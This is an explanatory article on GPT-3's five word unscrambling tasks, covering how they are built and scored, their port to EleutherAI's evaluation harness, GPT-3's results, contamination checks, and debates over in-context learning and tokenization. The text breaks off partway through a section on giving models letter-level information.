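# GPT-3's word unscrambling tasks as tests of in-context learning

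## How the five tasks are built, prompted and scored

The GPT-3 word unscrambling tasks are five synthetic tests in which a language model receives a distorted English word and must write the original. OpenAI introduced them in 2020 with GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used them to test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar procedure from a handful of examples. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models and tools, later added them to its evaluation software under the name "unscramble".

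### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI trained eight models of the same general design for the paper, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts). The name GPT-3 on its own refers to the largest. All eight process text as tokens, units that are often a whole word or part of one. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of a word, which matters a good deal for tasks about single letters.

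Researchers usually adapted such a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labeled examples and changing its weights. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues. They called this in-context learning. The model gets an instruction, some solved examples, or both, and has to complete a new case by predicting what comes next. Their definition leaves open whether the model learns something new or recognizes a pattern from its training data.

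A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no solved example. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt has K examples, usually between 10 and 100. The context window, the longest text a model can take in at once, sets the upper limit. It was 2,048 tokens for all eight models. For the word tasks, K was 100.

Most of the paper's benchmarks were existing ones, such as reading comprehension and translation, and a model's training data may have contained similar exercises. Brown and colleagues also wanted tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training data. Artificially scrambled common words seemed to qualify, although they said they could not be certain.

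### The five distortions

The *cycled letters* task (CL in the paper) moves letters from one end of the word to the other without changing their order. The paper's example is "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", where the final "ly" has moved to the front.

Two tasks use anagrams. *Anagrams 1* (A1) keeps the first and last letters in place and shuffles the letters between them, as in "criroptuon" for "corruption". *Anagrams 2* (A2) keeps the first two and last two letters in place, as in "opoepnnt" for "opponent", and is easier because fewer letters are shuffled.

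*Random insertion* (RI) keeps the letters in order but puts a random punctuation mark or space between each adjacent pair, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". Brown and colleagues also call it symbol insertion. *Reversed words* (RW) spells the word backwards, as in "stcejbo" for "objects".

All five tasks use the same list of the 10,000 most frequent English words of 5 to 14 letters, based on counts that the computer scientist Peter Norvig published in 2009. The list evidently includes names in lower case, since one of the paper's sample items is "volkswagen". Every answer is therefore a word that would have appeared often in GPT-3's training data, and only the distortion is new. Each task has 10,000 items, so the scores are fairly precise, with a standard error from word sampling of at most half a percentage point.

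The length limits allow five-letter words, but anagrams 2 as defined leaves only one of their letters free to move, so the "scrambled" word is the word itself. A six-letter word has two possible arrangements, one of them correct. Unless OpenAI filtered out such cases, some items only require the model to copy the word.

### How many answers fit

One way to compare the tasks is to count the letter strings that could be the original word, assuming the solver already knows the rule. In "corruption" eight letters lie between the fixed ends, including two "o"s and two "r"s. Swapping identical letters changes nothing, so there are 8!/(2!·2!) = 10,080 arrangements. In "opponent" the free letters are "p", "o", "n" and "e", all different, which gives 4! = 24.

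Those two examples exaggerate the gap between the anagram tasks because the words differ in length. Under the anagrams 2 rule, "corruption" would have six free letters, including two r's, which gives 6!/2! = 360 arrangements, 1/28 as many as under anagrams 1.

Cycling leaves far fewer candidates. A ten-letter word such as "inevitably" has at most ten rotations, or nine if the distortion always changes the word. Random insertion and reversal leave exactly one candidate each. A solver can recover "succession" by dropping the non-letters or taking every second character, and "objects" by reading from right to left.

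The table gives the number of candidates for words of several lengths, assuming no letter repeats. Most long words do repeat a letter, so their true anagram counts are lower.

| Task | 5 letters | 8 letters | 10 letters | 14 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams 1 | 6 | 720 | 40,320 | 479,001,600 |
| Anagrams 2 | 1 | 24 | 720 | 3,628,800 |
| Cycled letters | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Random insertion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
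| Reversed words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and a solver with a good vocabulary does not need to check them one at a time. The counts show which tasks require some kind of search, but they predict GPT-3's accuracy poorly. GPT-3 failed almost completely on reversed words, where there is only one candidate.

Brown and colleagues make the point about search by writing that cycled letters and the two anagram tasks "are not bijective" (one-to-one), by which they mean that the scrambled string does not determine the original word. For example, "blesta" is a rotation of both "stable" and "tables". "Trial" and "trail" have the same first and last letters and the same letters between, so anagrams 1 can turn either into the same string. Even anagrams 2 can produce the same string from "conversation" and "conservation". In such cases, a solver can only guess which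 word was scrambled.

The term is slightly loose, because random insertion is not one-to-one either. One word can yield many distorted strings, depending on which symbols are inserted. But each of those strings leads back to a single word, and the solver only has to work in that direction.

### One instruction for five tasks

The paper's appendix has a sample prompt for each task, all with the same instruction, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:". The distorted word and an equals sign follow, and the model has to supply the original word. Besides "volwskagen" for "volkswagen", the samples include "skicts" for "sticks" in anagrams 1, "r e!c.i p r o c.a/l" for "reciprocal" in random insertion and "taefed" for "defeat" in reversed words.

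The instruction doesn't specify how the word was distorted. It suits the anagram tasks well enough, but random insertion doesn't scramble the letters at all, and a reader asked to unscramble "taefed" has no reason to think of reversal in particular. In the zero-shot setting, the model therefore has to guess the procedure from one distorted word. A person could probably do this for the random-insertion version of "reciprocal", but might well treat "taefed" as an ordinary anagram. Solved examples show the procedure, so the difference between zero-shot and few-shot scores on these tasks comes partly from the examples making the task clearer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this problem with zero-shot prompts in general, which they call "unfairly hard" in some cases.

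With 100 examples in a window of 2,048 tokens, each example can take up about 20 tokens. That is enough for a line such as "taefed = defeat" but hardly enough to repeat the eleven-word instruction each time, so the instruction presumably appeared once, above the examples.

For tasks in which the model writes its own answer, Brown and colleagues generated text by beam search with a width of four, which keeps the four most promising partial answers at each step. They report the word tasks as accuracy, which here appears to mean exact match. If so, "coruption" would get no credit, and neither would "trail" where the list has "trial", although the two words use the same letters.

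### From OpenAI's files to EleutherAI's harness

OpenAI published the first version of the test items on 28 May 2020 in *GPT-3* (2020), a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. It has since archived the repository, which was last changed on 18 September 2020, according to the *GPT-3* page on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Each task has a compressed file in which every entry has two fields, "context" and "completion".

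The files seem to lack the instruction. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists the same data in its catalogue, with 10,000 examples in each word task. The cycled-letters set takes up about 579 KiB there, or some 59 bytes per example. The instruction alone is 63 characters long, while 59 bytes is enough for the distorted word, the equals sign, the answer and some formatting. Anyone who wants the paper's prompt therefore has to add the instruction.

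EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness runs language models on many benchmarks through a common interface. On 5 July 2023, Hailey Schoelkopf created EleutherAI's *unscramble* (2023) on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, to bring the word tasks into the harness. The entry contains a short loading script and no data. The code in Hugging Face's *Unscramble dataset* fetches the five files from OpenAI's repository whenever someone loads a task. The script labels all the items of a task as one "validation" split, with no separate training set from which to draw examples.

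The harness groups the five tasks under the name "unscramble". The group's README, GitHub's *Unscramble*, lists them as anagrams1, anagrams2, cycle_letters, random_insertion and reversed_words. The only equivalence check listed there is against version 0.3.0 of the harness, EleutherAI's own earlier implementation, so a match would not establish that the tasks follow OpenAI's procedure.

A harness task has a configuration file that sets the prompt, the metric and where the model stops writing. In LM Evaluation Harness' tutorial *your first task*, the standard pattern for written answers is to generate text without random sampling until a stop string appears, then score it by exact match. The unscrambling tasks very probably follow this pattern, with a line break as the stop string. The default number of examples in the prompt is zero in LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference*,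 unless the task's file or the user sets another value.

A run with that default cannot reproduce the tasks' best-known scores, because those come from prompts with 100 solved examples. On random insertion, GPT-3 scored 67.2% with 100 examples and 8.26% with none. The default run might not match the paper's zero-shot scores either. If the harness passes the "context" field to the model unchanged, the prompt is only "lyinevitab =", with no instruction or example to show what should follow. That is a harder test than any in the paper, and a low score on it would be little evidence of how well the model handles letters.

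A closer replication would use 100 examples and put the instruction in the configuration's "description" field, which places it before the examples. Two smaller differences would remain. The harness separates examples with a blank line by default, while Brown and colleagues used one or two line breaks depending on the task. The tutorial's setting also always takes the single most probable next token rather than running a beam search.

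### Whether the tasks still load

The tasks' packaging is out of date. Harness users load Hugging Face data through a library called datasets, which dropped support for loading scripts in version 4.0.0. The unscramble entry depends on such a script, and EleutherAI's last recorded change to it was on 2 November 2023. Other benchmarks have had the same problem. NelsonGc, in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, reported the failure for GAIA, a test of AI assistants, and the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003* includes the line of library code responsible, which stops the program with an error if it finds a script in the dataset's folder.

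The harness developers first responded by "temporarily" holding the datasets library below 4.0.0 in version 0.4.9.1, released on 4 August 2025 (EleutherAI, 2025; release notes in Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of lm-eval*). They had already moved some other tasks, including the physical-reasoning test PIQA, to copies in Parquet, a plain data format that needs no script. There is no sign that they did the same for unscramble, which is not among the dozen task fixes listed in the release notes for version 0.4.12 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*).

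Anyone who loads the unscramble group with the current datasets library should therefore expect an error. With version 3.6.0 or earlier, the script should still work if the user allows the library to run code from the dataset's folder and OpenAI's repository stays online. Hugging Face also has a separate port of random insertion, called unscramble_insertions, which uses a different copy of the data. OpenAI's files are plain lists of word pairs, so a few lines of code can read them without any of this packaging.

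## What GPT-3's scores showed about learning from examples

With 100 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 restored about two thirds of the random-insertion words and nearly 40% of the words in cycled letters and anagrams 2. With only the instruction, it rarely restored any. Brown and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the model learns the tasks from the prompt. Their scores for the largest model, as percentages of words restored, were:

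| Prompt | Cycled letters | Anagrams 1 | Anagrams 2 | Random insertion | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.66 | 2.28 | 8.91 | 8.26 | 0.09 |
| One-shot | 21.7 | 8.62 | 25.9 | 45.4 | 0.48 |
| Few-shot (K = 100) | 37.9 | 15.1 | 39.7 | 67.2 | 0.44 |

With one example instead of 100, GPT-3's accuracy drops by 32% to 43% on the four tasks it can do at all, less than the "half or more" that Brown and colleagues describe. Their description fits some of the smaller models better. The accuracy of the model with 13 billion parameters falls by 76% on random insertion, from 27.3% to 6.62%, and by 56% on anagrams 1.

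The slip understates the effect of a single example. The first example accounts for about half of GPT-3's total gain on cycled letters and the two anagram tasks, and for 63% of its gain on random insertion. The other 99 examples add between 6 and 22 percentage points on these four tasks. They don't help on reversed words, where GPT-3 got 48 of the 10,000 words right with one example and 44 with 100.

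### Accuracy and model size

All eight models took the same tests. With 100 examples, accuracy rose at every step in size on four of the five tasks:

| Parameters | Random insertion | Cycled letters | Anagrams 2 | Anagrams 1 | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.11 | 4.63 | 1.94 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 0.28 | 9.27 | 4.80 | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 2.19 | 10.7 | 7.59 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
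| 1.3 billion | 4.18 | 14.5 | 9.87 | 3.05 | 0.17 |
| 2.7 billion | 6.61 | 16.7 | 12.6 | 3.81 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 5.49 | 0.30 |
| 13 billion | 27.3 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 8.38 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 67.2 | 37.9 | 39.7 | 15.1 | 0.44 |

Scores on cycled letters rise fairly steadily, by 1 to 10 points at each step up in model size. Random insertion starts near zero and gains 56 of its 67 points in the last two steps. Researchers disagree about whether a curve like this means that a new ability has appeared suddenly. The order of difficulty also changes with size. The smallest model does much worse on random insertion than on cycled letters, the 13-billion-parameter model does about equally well on both, and GPT-3 does far better on random insertion than on any of the other four tasks.

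Few-shot scores on the reversed words task barely improve with model size. The largest model has the best score, 0.44%, which is hardly higher than that of the 13-billion-parameter model, though the smaller model has less than a tenth of the parameters.

### The learning curves for random insertion

Brown and colleagues introduce the paper's main idea with an early graph of results on the random insertion task. It plots accuracy against the number of examples for models of different sizes, with and without a written instruction. They call the lines "in-context learning curves", though the models receive no further training as examples are added.

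Accuracy rises with more examples and when the prompt includes the instruction. It rises faster with added examples in larger models, and Brown and colleagues conclude from this that larger models make better use of the information in a prompt.

On this task, GPT-3 stands out from the 13-billion-parameter model mainly for how much it gains from a single example. GPT-3 gains 37 percentage points from its first example, whereas the smaller model could have gained at most 6.62, because that was its entire one-shot score. Between one example and 100, the two improve by nearly the same amount, with GPT-3 gaining 21.8 points and the smaller model 20.7.

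That impressive result has two possible explanations. GPT-3 may be better at working out the rule from one example, or both models may work out the rule and GPT-3 may just be better at applying it.

### The case for learning at test time

Brown and colleagues argue that GPT-3 cannot do the tasks without examples, and that tasks this artificial are unlikely to occur in its training data. They conclude that "the model really does appear to learn these tasks at test time".

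Brown and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion of limitations, where they describe a spectrum of ways GPT-3 might perform a task from examples. At one end, the training data contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognizes a familiar task in a new format, or adapts a general skill such as question answering to a particular style. At the far end, it learns a skill "entirely de novo" (from nothing). They do not know where GPT-3 falls on this spectrum and expect the answer to vary by task. They think translation must be learned in training, while word scrambling is among the tasks most likely to be learned de novo.

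The first premise is weaker than it looks, because the instruction doesn't specify how the word was distorted. The examples may supply that information rather than teach a new skill.

If examples only clarified the request, they should help least on the anagram tasks, where the instruction is roughly right. The scores show some sign of this. Going from no examples to 100 multiplies accuracy by 10 on cycled letters and by 8 on random insertion, but by less than 7 on anagrams 1 and less than 5 on anagrams 2. Still, a clearer request seems unlikely to explain all of a fivefold or sixfold gain. Part of it may come from the examples showing which letters stay in place. The instruction omits this information, which greatly narrows the search.

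Brown and colleagues report no zero-shot test in which the prompt states the rule, such as "this word is spelled backwards" or "remove the punctuation marks and spaces". Without this simple control, the zero-shot scores don't show whether GPT-3 lacked the skill or the prompt did not make the task clear.

The second premise, that the tasks were new to GPT-3, is also questionable. Scrambled-word puzzles are common on the web, and a joke text that has circulated since 2003 shuffles all but the first and last letters of every word, exactly as anagrams 1 does. GPT-3 may well have had some practice at that task during training. The premise is more believable for cycled letters and random insertion, which are more unusual.

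### What the contamination check found

OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for the test items. It split each benchmark into "dirty" items, which share a sequence of N words with some training document, and "clean" items, which do not. For most benchmarks, N was between 8 and 13. An item such as "taefed = defeat" is only two words long, so OpenAI set N to 2 for four of the word tasks. N was 7 for random insertion, where the inserted spaces break a word into pieces.

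If GPT-3 had memorized answers, it should do worse on the clean items. The few-shot results were:

| Task | Dirty items | All items (%) | Dirty items (%) | Clean items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams 1 | 327 | 15.0 | 49.8 | 13.8 |
| Anagrams 2 | 705 | 40.2 | 76.2 | 37.4 |
| Cycled letters | 73 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 38.7 |
| Random insertion | 8,565 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| Reversed words | 660 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

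Both anagram scores are a relative 7 to 8% lower on clean items. Brown and colleagues inspected the matches and found few real unscramblings. Most were palindromes or trivial items in which the "scrambled" word is the word itself, as in "kayak = kayak". Any web page that repeats a word twice in a row will match such an item. These items only require copying, so removing them makes the test harder and lowers the score even if GPT-3 memorized nothing.

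This explanation is convincing for the anagrams, and it slightly strengthens the case that GPT-3 learned from examples. If most of the 705 dirty items in anagrams 2 are copies, they could account for up to 7 of the 8.91 points GPT-3 scored with no examples, and it would have almost no real zero-shot ability to unscramble words.

This explanation works less well for reversed words. English has perhaps a few dozen common palindromes of five letters or more, far fewer than the 660 matches. Palindromes could easily account for the ten or so dirty items that GPT-3 got right, but most of the matches need another explanation. A few may be genuine reversed pairs from word lists or puzzles. If so, they helped GPT-3 little, since it got more than 98% of the dirty items wrong.

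The check marked 86% of random-insertion items as dirty, but this figure means little. The check ignored the punctuation and spacing that the task adds to words, so it produced many false matches. Accuracy was almost identical on clean and dirty items.

The totals in this table differ slightly from the main scores because OpenAI ran the contamination check with a different random seed, and so with different examples in the prompt. This also explains why the paper's text gives 66.9% for random insertion, 38.6% for cycled letters and 40.2% for anagrams 2, while its main table gives 67.2%, 37.9% and 39.7%. The figures in the text match the contamination run. Changing the examples moved these scores by less than one point, although two runs are not much evidence.

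The check makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was repeating memorized answers. But the check could not detect whether GPT-3 had trained on the same kind of puzzle with other words or in another layout, which is the possibility that matters for the claim that GPT-3 learned from examples.

### Nostalgebraist's objections

In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), written within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that a paper about learning from examples had dozens of graphs of accuracy against model size but only two of accuracy against the number of examples. One, for a set of language-understanding tests called SuperGLUE, is nearly flat after the first example. The other is the random-insertion graph, which nostalgebraist missed on a first reading and then found "more impressive", though not enough to change the verdict.

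The deeper objection, which nostalgebraist illustrated with arithmetic, is that the synthetic tasks are "insufficiently theorized". If GPT-3 had learned real arithmetic from its training text, it would hardly need examples, because the plus sign already has its usual meaning. If it instead had a general ability to pick up any formal system from examples, including made-up ones, that would be remarkable for a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that OpenAI meant to claim it. The remaining possibility is that GPT-3 knows how to add and uses the examples to recognize that the prompt calls for addition. But the arithmetic prompts contained 50 examples, far more than that would require, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could convey that the first 49 had not.

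The word tasks are a better test of learning from examples than arithmetic is, because a string like "taefed =" has no standard meaning and the first few examples help show what to do with it. It is still unclear how much the later examples add, especially since these prompts have 100. A person would probably be sure of any of the five rules after three or four examples. If GPT-3 keeps improving well beyond that point, it is getting something from the examples other than the identity of the task. The published one-shot and few-shot scores don't show whether it does, because the whole improvement might come between the first example and the tenth.

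Many commenters disagreed with the post. One pointed to the large gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores on arithmetic and similar tasks. GPT-3's weights do not change between the two, so the commenter inferred that the model must have a general ability to detect and continue patterns. But a clearer request would also raise scores without changing any weights, so the gap alone does not establish such an ability. Another commenter listed random insertion among several tasks on which accuracy rises sharply at some model size, and read this as evidence of general reasoning. Nostalgebraist replied that the jumps in the graphs looked like noise. That may be true of some of the small benchmarks, but it cannot be true of random insertion, where accuracy rose from 27.3% to 67.2% on 10,000 words, far more than sampling error could explain.

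The most useful idea in the exchange was nostalgebraist's proposal to compare real arithmetic with "fake arithmetics", in which the symbols follow invented rules. A model that only recognizes familiar tasks should fail at these. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist withdrew some of the harsher remarks and admitted not having realized that OpenAI saw few-shot prompting as a practical tool, but still objected to describing it as learning.

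### Recognizing a task or learning it

Other researchers have since tried to separate these two explanations by experiment, though on other tasks. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue that examples mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned, a view close to nostalgebraist's. They tested French-to-English translation on two of the smaller GPT-3 models. On the larger one, a bare prompt with the names of the languages and a colon scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while ten examples in the original paper's format scored 27.9. On the smaller model, the ten examples scored slightly higher than the bare prompt, 25.1 to 23.5.

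Translation is the most favorable case for this view, since nobody could learn French from ten sentences. In contrast, one example can convey the entire rule for reversing a word. The finding therefore does not carry over to the word tasks, but a related observation probably does. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that in zero-shot failures, the model often continued with another French sentence, or with a row of blanks for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation. They recommend that benchmarks count such cases separately from failed attempts.

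GPT-3's word unscrambling scores may show the same problem. With no examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got 0.00% on cycled letters, 0.00% on anagrams 1 and 0.01% on anagrams 2, while the smaller 760-million-parameter model got 2.85%, 0.40% and 2.69%. With one example, the larger model scored higher than the smaller one on all three tasks. The larger model probably already had the skill, but wrote something other than an answer until it was given an example.

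Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the examples in a prompt need to be correct. They gave six language models, including GPT-3, 16 examples each from classification and multiple-choice tasks, and replaced the right answers with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points. It also stopped rising much after about eight examples. The models needed the examples to show the range of possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format.

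If GPT-3 could learn to unscramble words without correct examples, it would do about as well after 100 lines such as "taefed = bottle" as after 100 correct ones. That seems unlikely. A sentiment task has two or three possible answers, and the model can already recognize a positive review. In unscrambling, the answer could be any of 10,000 words, and only correct pairs show the rule. The experiment would be easy to run, but shuffling the correct answers within a prompt would not be enough, because a model could in principle match "taefed" to "defeat" by its letters wherever "defeat" appeared. The wrong answers would have to be words that don't solve any of the scrambles in the prompt.

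The study closest to this dispute is Pan, Gao and colleagues' *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). They define task recognition as the part of performance that depends on the inputs and answers in a prompt but not on which answer belongs to which input. They define task learning as the ability to learn a new mapping from inputs to answers using the prompt's examples. They measured recognition by randomizing the answers, as Min and colleagues had done. They measured learning by removing the instruction and replacing the answers with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that "positive" might become "1" in one prompt and "0" in the next.

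Researchers tested GPT-3 models of four sizes and two other model families on 16 classification datasets. Even the smallest GPT-3 model showed task recognition, beating chance by about 10 points with eight examples, and recognition hardly improved with more examples or more parameters. Task learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well when arbitrary symbols replaced the real answers.

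By this standard, unscrambling looks much more like task learning, since accuracy rises with model size and with examples. The fit is imperfect because Pan and colleagues found that small models gain almost nothing from extra examples, yet even the 125-million-parameter model went from 0.62% to 4.63% on cycled letters. Larger models may also know more about how words are spelled, which would raise their scores even if every model recognized the task equally well. Pan and colleagues' classification tasks largely avoid this confound.

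Two later studies suggest that recognizing a task and learning it are also distinct abilities inside the model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Disabling the recognition heads made models lose track of the task, while disabling the learning heads mainly made their answers less accurate. The learning heads mattered most when a model had to write a free answer instead of choosing from fixed labels. Unscrambling requires a free answer, so this result also favors the view that it depends on learning, though the evidence comes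 from other models and tasks.

GPT-3 could still have been drawing on skills it learned in training. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be "an advanced form" of recognition, in which the model maps the examples back to something from its training. For unscrambling, the best test would be a word version of nostalgebraist's fake arithmetic. It would use an invented distortion, stranger than any of OpenAI's five tasks and unlikely to appear in a puzzle book or on a web page, such as swapping the second letter with the fifth and doubling the last. If accuracy on it rose with the number of examples, as it does on cycled letters, the case for learning at test time would be much stronger.

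## How far the tokenizer explains the failures

GPT-3 restored fewer than 1 in 200 reversed words, although each has only one possible answer and 100 examples make the rule obvious. A common explanation is the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers called tokens before it reaches the model. All five tasks depend on individual letters, but a token usually stands for several letters.

### From letters to token numbers

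GPT-3's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) traces BPE to a compression algorithm and describes it as the de facto standard for language models. BPE builds a vocabulary before the model starts training. It starts with the 256 possible bytes, which include the individual English letters. It then repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighboring tokens in a large sample of text and merges the pair into a new token. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 entries: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and a marker for the end of a document.

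To encode new text, the tokenizer first splits it into words, usually keeping the space before a word as part of it. Within each word, it starts from single bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them until no more apply. It then replaces each piece with its number in the vocabulary. With its leading space, " mayonnaise" becomes " may", "onna" and "ise", or 743, 6415 and 786. The more common " cheese" is a single token, 9891. The capital letters C, H, E and S are tokens 34, 39, 36 and 50, but the number 9891 has no connection to them.

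Suppose a tokenizer has learned only two merges, "t" with "h" and then "th" with "e". It encodes "the" as one token. Reversing the word gives "eht", where no "t" comes before an "h", so neither merge applies and the tokenizer produces three tokens, "e", "h" and "t". GPT-3's merges reflect letter sequences that are common in ordinary text, and scrambling breaks up most of these.

A small change in spelling or spacing can alter how the tokenizer splits a word. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gives the example of "dictionary", which is a single token with a leading space but becomes "d" and "ictionary" without one. The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary".

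A person can see that "stcejbo" and "objects" have the same seven letters. GPT-3 receives text as token numbers, so it has to get from the numbers for "stcejbo" to the numbers for "objects", and the two sets may have nothing in common. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, writing that success on the word tasks involves "understanding and pulling apart" the substructure of tokens.

### The case against the encoding

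Some early users of GPT-3 noticed that it was much worse at rhymes, puns and anagrams than its skill at parody would suggest, and argued that the tokenizer's encoding was the likely cause. A model that never receives the letters has to learn indirectly which words look or sound alike, largely by memorizing pairs. If these users are right, a low anagram score partly reflects the encoding and is weaker evidence about the model's ability to learn from examples. They also expected larger models to improve only slowly on such tasks while the encoding stayed the same.

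The best evidence offered for the tokenizer explanation came from arithmetic. GPT-3's accuracy rose several-fold when large numbers were written with commas, which divide the digits into short groups that the tokenizer handles more consistently. Written arithmetic may also use commas more often than not, so the encoding might not fully explain the improvement.

OpenAI had a practical reason to use BPE, which can shorten text to about a third of its length in characters, so about three times as much fits in the context window. With one token per character, a random-insertion example for an eight-letter word would take about 27 tokens. A hundred such examples would take about 2,700 tokens, more than GPT-3's window of 2,048.

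### Which tasks leave the letters visible

The critique fits the order of GPT-3's scores fairly well. GPT-3 did best on random insertion, where the inserted punctuation and spaces expose the word's spelling. The tokenizer does not merge letters with punctuation, apart from a few contractions such as "'s", so every letter in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" has its own token, sometimes with a space attached.

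The other tasks differ in how much of the original letter sequence they preserve. Cycling a ten-letter word keeps eight of its nine pairs of neighboring letters, so some of the original tokens may survive too. Anagrams 2 guarantees only the first and last pairs, and anagrams 1 guarantees none. Reversal flips every pair, leaving almost nothing intact except double letters. GPT-3's scores decline in roughly the same order.

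The amount of search cannot explain this order of difficulty, since neither random insertion, the easiest task, nor reversed words, the hardest, requires any. But the tokenizer explanation is an inference from the scores. Brown and colleagues did not test it, though they could have by separating the letters in the reversed words. Random insertion is also easy because its letters are already in the right order.

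A model can fail even when the tokenizer gives it separate letters. The smallest model in the paper did far worse on random insertion than on cycled letters, so it apparently could not put a word together from letters it received one by one.

### Spelling words out in the prompt

If the encoding is the obstacle, separating the letters should help. Early users reported that GPT-3 seemed to solve anagrams considerably better with a space between letters, but they gave no scores.

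In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect on davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, by asking it to reverse strings of letters and to unscramble words in which any letter could have moved. Putting hyphens or spaces between the letters, in both the questions and the answers, raised accuracy on reversal from 46.4% to 75.8%. But it lowered accuracy on unscrambling from 50.8% to 16.2%, the opposite of what the early users had reported.

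Huang and colleagues suggest that separating the letters may make GPT-3's training less useful. This is plausible for unscrambling, because the answer is a real word that the model can normally write in one or two familiar tokens but has to spell out when the letters are separated. A fairer test would separate the letters only in the question, as random insertion does, but Huang and colleagues did not try this with GPT-3.

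The model that reversed 46.4% of the strings without any special formatting used essentially the same encoding as the original GPT-3, so the encoding does not make reversal impossible. The comparison with the original GPT-3's score of 0.44% is rough, because the strings could be nonsense such as "txpraa", which tends to break into short tokens.

In May 2022 Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice president of product, posted a more elaborate workaround. In posts quoted by the blogger Yuvi, Welinder called GPT-3 "surprisingly bad at reversing words" and said that teaching it to reason could get around the problem. The prompt works through "alphabet" as an example:

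1. Write the letters with spaces between them.
2. Number them from 1 to 8.
3. Write the numbered letters in reverse order.
4. Remove the numbers.
5. Join the letters into groups of two, then four, then the whole word, "tebahpla".

This prompt changes the encoding, but it also spreads the work over dozens of predictions, compared with one or two in the ordinary task, and uses numbers to mark each letter's position. A success therefore doesn't show which change mattered.

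Numbering the letters may matter a good deal. In a 2022 online discussion of reversed text, one participant described fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on space-separated letters followed by the same letters in reverse. The model failed to learn the pattern even after long training, but learned it right away when each letter had a number beside it. This is an informal recollection, but it suggests that keeping track of position is a separate difficulty. Another participant gave GPT-3 Welinder's example and then a whole sentence of reversed words, and GPT-3 rearranged the words instead of their letters.

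Yuvi tried the step-by-step approach on GPT-J, an EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters. The model failed to unscramble "insomnia" and "protest" when given ordinary examples, but succeeded with the longer step-by-step prompt. Yuvi describes these cases as cherry-picked, so they show only that the method can work.

### How models learn to spell

Welinder's first step works only if the model can identify the letters in a token. Tokenized text rarely provides this information directly, but in a test that covered about 60% of the vocabulary, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 spelled roughly 85% of the tokens correctly after a single example. If the original GPT-3 could spell nearly as well, an inability to spell cannot be the main reason it failed on more than 99% of reversed words.

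Kaushal and Mahowald looked for this knowledge inside several models. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. For every letter, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the embedding alone whether the token contained that letter. Half the tokens in each set contained the letter. They kept all forms of a word together in either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not be trained on "stock" and then tested on "stocks".

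The probes reached an average F1 score of 93.7 out of 100 on GPT-J's embeddings. F1 combines how often a probe's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The probes scored 84.3 on embeddings from GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and 48.4 on random embeddings, which is about the level of guessing. They tested only whether a letter was present in a word, and knowing that is not enough to reverse the word or to tell "trial" from "trail".

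Some of a model's knowledge of which letters a word contains comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognizes adverbs can often guess that they contain one. However, probes given only grammatical information scored between 52 and 61, far below probes given the real embeddings.

Kaushal and Mahowald's other explanation is that the encoding is inconsistent. They estimate that a long word like "dictionary" appears in more than 200 tokenizations once its variants and misspellings are included. Learning how the tokens are spelled would help a model treat all of these as related. To test the idea, they trained simple word embeddings on text with some words split at random. Splitting 5% of the words raised the probe score from 63.2 to 66.0, while splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3. The effect is small, and they did not test it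 on a full language model.

### Giving a model the letters

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained T5-small, a Google model with subword tokens, to store letters separately. They used a method called interchange intervention training and assigned each letter of a token its own block of 16 numbers inside the network. During training, they copied the block for "d" from the input "def" over the block for "c" in "abc". This changed the correct reversal from "cba" to "dba", and the model had to produce the new answer. It could do this reliably only if each block represented its letter.

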